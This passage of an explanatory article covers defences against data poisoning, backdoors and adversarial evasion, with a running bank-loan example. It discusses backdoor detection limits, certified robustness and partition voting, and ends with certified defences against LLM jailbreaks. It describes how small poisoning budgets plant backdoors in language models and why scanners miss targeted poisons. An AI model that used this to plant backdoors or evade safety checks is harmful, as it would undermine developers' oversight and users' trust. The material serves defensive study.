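Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility from the theory of targeted poisoning, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender errs about 0.1% of the time, up to that constant. If it affects one input in a thousand, the guarantee may be no better than random guessing. The defender learns replacement functions from several samples of the model's answers and flags an input if most of the replacements disagree with the model on it. Rarer backdoors are easier to flag because each sample is less likely to include altered answers.

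Some models allow a much faster defence. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if inputs are evenly spread, it takes about 20 questions to single out one input in a million. The defender can flag any input that takes unusually many questions.

Christiano and colleagues also proved that, given standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits. The proof uses obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. Training doesn't normally produce scrambled programs, so the proof doesn't rule out an efficient defence for ordinary neural networks. The positive result, however, is of little use for large networks. If a network's VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would be useful only for backdoors that affect far fewer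 than one input in a billion.

The theorem also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that hiding the backdoor would be too easy if attackers could choose the trigger themselves. An attacker who wants the bank to approve Dana has chosen the input, so the theorem doesn't protect the bank.

### Why targeted poisoning leaves scanners little to find

Microsoft's scanner searches for a string that changes the answers to many different questions, but targeted poisoning without a trigger doesn't create such a string. In the example with six points on a line, the poison moved the border between two classes from 5 to 3.6. Clean records could have produced the same border, so it isn't suspicious in itself.

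Testing the model on Dana's form wouldn't show whether it had been tampered with. A loan model with 92% accuracy gets about 800 of 10,000 test cases wrong without any attack, so a wrong answer on her form could be an ordinary mistake. The two repair methods from June 2026 don't help much either, because they rely on similarities between the effects of different triggers.

Poison can also give a language model a general bias, such as a preference for one product, that appears even on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such behaviour. The clean model would learn the bias along with everything else, and the two models would no longer differ.

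The training data may contain better evidence than the finished model, but the filters that Geiping and colleagues tried on clean-label poisons did little better than guessing. If Dana defaults and the bank becomes suspicious, it could use influence functions to estimate which training records contributed most to her approval, then check where those records came from. This would work only if the bank had kept the records, and by then it would already have made the loan.

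## Can a particular prediction be guaranteed?

Before the bank lends to Dana, it wants to know that nobody could have flipped her prediction. A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated limit, such as a maximum change to the input or a maximum number of altered training records. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but not attacks that exceed the limit.

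A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. If the model wrongly approves Dana, a certificate proves only that small changes wouldn't reverse the approval. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's prediction is both correct and certified for the stated limit.

Linear models are easy to certify. In the earlier example of a lender's model with 1,000 features and weights of +0.1 or −0.1, an applicant needed a total above zero but had −1. Changing each feature by at most $s$ changes the total by at most 1,000 × 0.1 × $s$, or $100s$, so an attacker can't flip the decision without changing at least one feature by more than 0.01.

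The same calculation is much harder for a deep network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe two kinds of methods in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Exact methods determine whether a successful change exists, while conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer. At the time, nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units.

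### Good results without a proof

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, does not prove that a particular prediction will withstand attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models on CIFAR-10 with a standard set of four attacks that may change each colour value by up to 8/255. In April 2026, its top model classified 73.71% of attacked pictures and 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. An undefended network scored 0% on attacked pictures and 94.78% on unaltered ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the top model, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

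The 73.71% is only the best result attackers have achieved so far. The second-place model scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. Bunzel still reports 75.28% and calls that model the most robust. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% in the same way.

The leaderboard also includes a small network with a proof that some of its predictions will withstand any attack within the limit. It classified 32.64% of pictures correctly under the standard attacks, and its certified accuracy, the share of pictures proven to stay correctly classified, is 32.24%. Future attacks within the limit therefore can't lower its score by more than 0.4 percentage points. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

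Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, however large the models and training sets become. They estimate from a small test with people that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer match their original labels. A score of 100% is therefore not a sensible goal for this test.

### Adding noise on purpose

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose predictions can have certificates. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer stays the same if an attacker moves the input by less than:

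$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gets the second most common label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.326 and 0.01 becomes −2.326. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

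The proof works by finding the classifier that would help the attacker most. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and 1% of the noisy copies get label B. The copies form a cloud around the input. The attacker's best case is a flat border with every B on the far side. This border is 2.326 standard deviations from the input, a distance of about 1.16. To make B the more common label, the attacker has to move the centre of the cloud past the border. Any other arrangement of the B's would require a move at least as large.

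This argument assumes nothing about the classifier's design, so it also works for large networks. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet photographs, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct with a certificate | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides details that the classifier needs.

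These radii are small compared with the changes made in many published attacks. They measure the straight-line distance between two pictures. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change 1,000 pixels by about 8 of the 255 steps each. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker who changes all 150,528 values in a photograph 224 pixels on each side equally can change each value by less than one step. The attacks on chatbots with a limit of 16/255 could move such a photograph about 20 times as far as a radius of 1.16.

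The probabilities are also estimates. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, $p_A$ could be slightly below 1, just as a test with no failures can't prove a failure rate of zero. With 100,000 copies, this limits the radius to about 3.8 times the noise level. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the smoothed classifier then gave no answer for 12% of pictures.

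Randomized smoothing protects against evasion but doesn't detect poisoning. If poisoned records caused the model to approve Dana, her approval can still get a certificate, because small changes to her form may not affect the decision.

### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a certificate against poisoning. To use it, a bank divides its training records into separate parts, trains a model on each part and uses the models' most common prediction. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record's contents. Inserting or removing a record therefore affects only one part and changes at most one model's prediction.

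Suppose 35 models vote to refuse Dana and 10 vote to approve her. Each vote that the attacker changes narrows the gap by two. After 12 changes, the vote is 23 to 22 and the bank still refuses her, but a thirteenth change would reverse the decision. The number of changes that the prediction can tolerate is half the gap, rounded down:

$$\left\lfloor\frac{35-10}{2}\right\rfloor = 12$$

Altering an existing record counts as two changes because it is equivalent to removing one record and inserting another, possibly in a different part. The refusal therefore holds even if six records are altered.

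The bank can calculate this number without knowing whether anyone has poisoned its data. If an attacker inserted or removed no more than 12 records, the clean data would have produced the same decision. This also applies to a form that contains a backdoor trigger. If the models approve an application for $20,037 by 35 votes to 10, a backdoor planted with 12 extra records can't have caused the approval.

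The disadvantage is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of inserted or removed pictures at which half of the test predictions were still correct and certified.

| Parts | Training pictures per part | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | About 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
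| 1,000 | About 50 | 44.52% | None, since accuracy is below 50% |

A vote can never tolerate more changes than half the number of parts, so more parts raise the maximum. But they also make each model less accurate, and on CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy outweighed the higher maximum. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, and with 1,200 parts, the vote on digits was 95.85% accurate and tolerated 448 changes.

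The CIFAR-10 certificates are too weak to cover the attacks in the poisoning experiments. The smallest budget that Xu and colleagues tried on their dog pictures was 0.1%, or 50 altered pictures, which counts as 100 changes. A vote among 50 models can't guarantee a prediction against more than 25 changes, though it might still withstand the attack in practice.

Much stronger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn visual features from all the pictures, without labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It doesn't cover clean-label poisons, which change the pictures instead.

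Partitioning is particularly hard to use for large language models. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need to split the training data into at least 500 parts, even if all the models agreed. Each part would contain about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every request.

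Further progress may have to come mainly from models that need less data, rather than from better ways of combining them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

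### How many changed labels would flip one prediction?

A bank can instead keep its training method and try to calculate how much poisoned data that method could tolerate. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change only training labels and wants one particular prediction. They look for the smallest number of label changes that would let some linear classifier fit all the labels and also give the attacker's answer on the target input.

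They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly, so they calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper bound, they train a classifier on the original data plus many copies of the target with the attacker's label, then count how many of the original examples it gets wrong.

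Gupta and colleagues tested this on 15 data sets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples. In one case, changing two labels among 1,404 handwritten digits made a linear classifier label a "0" as a "4". The average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for these digits, to about 31%, for a set of loan applications.

The lower bounds were much weaker. On the largest data set, a set of census records, the average upper bound was 2,542 labels, but the lower bound was zero for about 85% of the test cases. The lower bound was above 500 for 5% of them, so the method can still be useful for some individual predictions.

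Another weakness of the definition is that it considers only classifiers that fit every label. Suppose 10,000 past borrowers had identical forms, and 5,100 of them repaid. An attacker would have to change 5,100 labels for the answer "default" to fit every record, but a bank that follows the majority would switch to "default" after only 101 changes. The high figure for the loan applications may therefore partly reflect how badly a linear rule fits them. Even the lower bound isn't a certificate for a model that makes mistakes on its training data, as most real loan models do.

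### Exact certificates for tiny models

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. A solver then looks for the most damaging attack and calculates an upper limit on the damage from any attack. When the damage from the worst attack found equals that limit, the answer is exact.

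The solved problems are very small. The models had one linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples, and the solver had an hour for each problem. On an artificial data set of 100 points, it found the exact answer only for attacks that changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid upper limit on the damage, but the real damage might be lower.

Sosnin and colleagues' guarantees also assume fixed initial weights and a fixed order of training data. Their experiments measured damage to a whole test set or to the training process. They explain how to adapt the calculation to a single target, but don't report testing this.

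*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives up exact answers to handle larger models. It tracks the range of values each weight could take under any allowed poisoning. If one weight could end up anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the model would refuse Dana throughout that range, the attacker can't get her approved by shifting that weight. To guarantee her refusal when there are many weights, the model has to refuse her for every combination of values within their ranges.

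The calculated ranges can be much wider than the real ones, because each training step adds to the uncertainty. Sosnin and colleagues found that existing methods of this kind gave a certified accuracy of 0% on the small data sets in their experiments. They attribute this to the data sets being smaller than those in earlier work.

### What no learner can avoid

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that under targeted poisoning, some extra error is unavoidable whatever the defence. This error grows roughly as $\sqrt{d\eta}$, where $d$ is the models' flexibility and $\eta$ is the poisoned share of the training data, so it roughly doubles if the attacker poisons four times as large a share.

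Noise-free data would make the problem much easier. If some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, the best achievable error grows only as $d\eta$, and a learner can achieve this without randomness. For $d = 1$ and a budget of 1%, $d\eta$ is 0.01 while $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 0.1. But loan data are noisy, because two people who give the same answers on the form can have different outcomes.

When the data is noisy, randomness makes an attack much less effective. In the earlier example of 10,000 identical borrowers, an attacker who altered 100 records could raise the error rate of a majority vote from 50% to about 98%. If the bank instead draws 101 records at random and follows their majority, the sample contains only one altered record on average, because the attacker doesn't know which records the bank will draw. One record changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied, so the error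 rate rises to about 58%.

This defence would fail if the attacker knew which 101 records the bank would draw. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that another use of randomness gives the same protection even when the attacker sees the random number. The bank first calculates how likely its random method is to answer "default". It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and answers "default" if the number is below that probability. If the attacker can raise the probability only from 50% to 58%, knowing the number helps only when it falls between 0.50 and 0.58, which happens 8% of the time.

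Collecting more data doesn't remove the limit if the poisoned share stays the same. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that for any learning method, there is a data source on which the attacker can force this much extra error at infinitely many training set sizes. The error in these results is averaged over randomly drawn targets, so even a guarantee of low error wouldn't certify the decision about Dana.

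### Which attacks the certificates cover

| Method | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Often resists it, but without a proof | No |
| Randomized smoothing | Yes, within a radius | No |
| Partition voting | No | Yes, up to a number of changed records |
| Abstract gradient training | No | Yes, for a given training procedure |
| Exact certification | Possible together with poisoning, but untested | Yes, for tiny models |

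Sosnin and colleagues suggest covering both kinds of attack with a single calculation in which the attacker can change both the training data and the test input. This would provide a certificate against a backdoor even if the defender didn't know the trigger. None of the methods can rule out edits to the finished weights.

For language models, most of this work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first formal certificate against them was SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and goes with the majority result. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always stops working once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces this with the weaker assumption that it usually stops working. Either guarantee could fail against a new kind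 of jailbreak that doesn't satisfy its assumption.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead randomly removes parts from copies of the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, and each copy keeps 20 of them at random. If an attacker has changed two words, about 64% of the copies contain neither. If nearly all copies of the original prompt lead to a refusal, most copies of the altered one will too. With four changed words, only about 40% of the copies avoid all of them, which is less than a majority, so the guarantee no longer holds.

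In tests on Llama 3, Cheng and colleagues' method reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result was measured on known attacks, and the certificate covers only a limited number of changes. A completely new prompt, or a long paragraph of instructions hidden in a web page, can easily exceed that limit. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses another gap, attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation.

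*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents what it describes as the first certificates against poisoning for generated text, including the tool calls an agent uses to carry out actions such as payments. Certificates against poisoning depend on the training data and procedure, so a bank that downloads a finished model generally can't add one.
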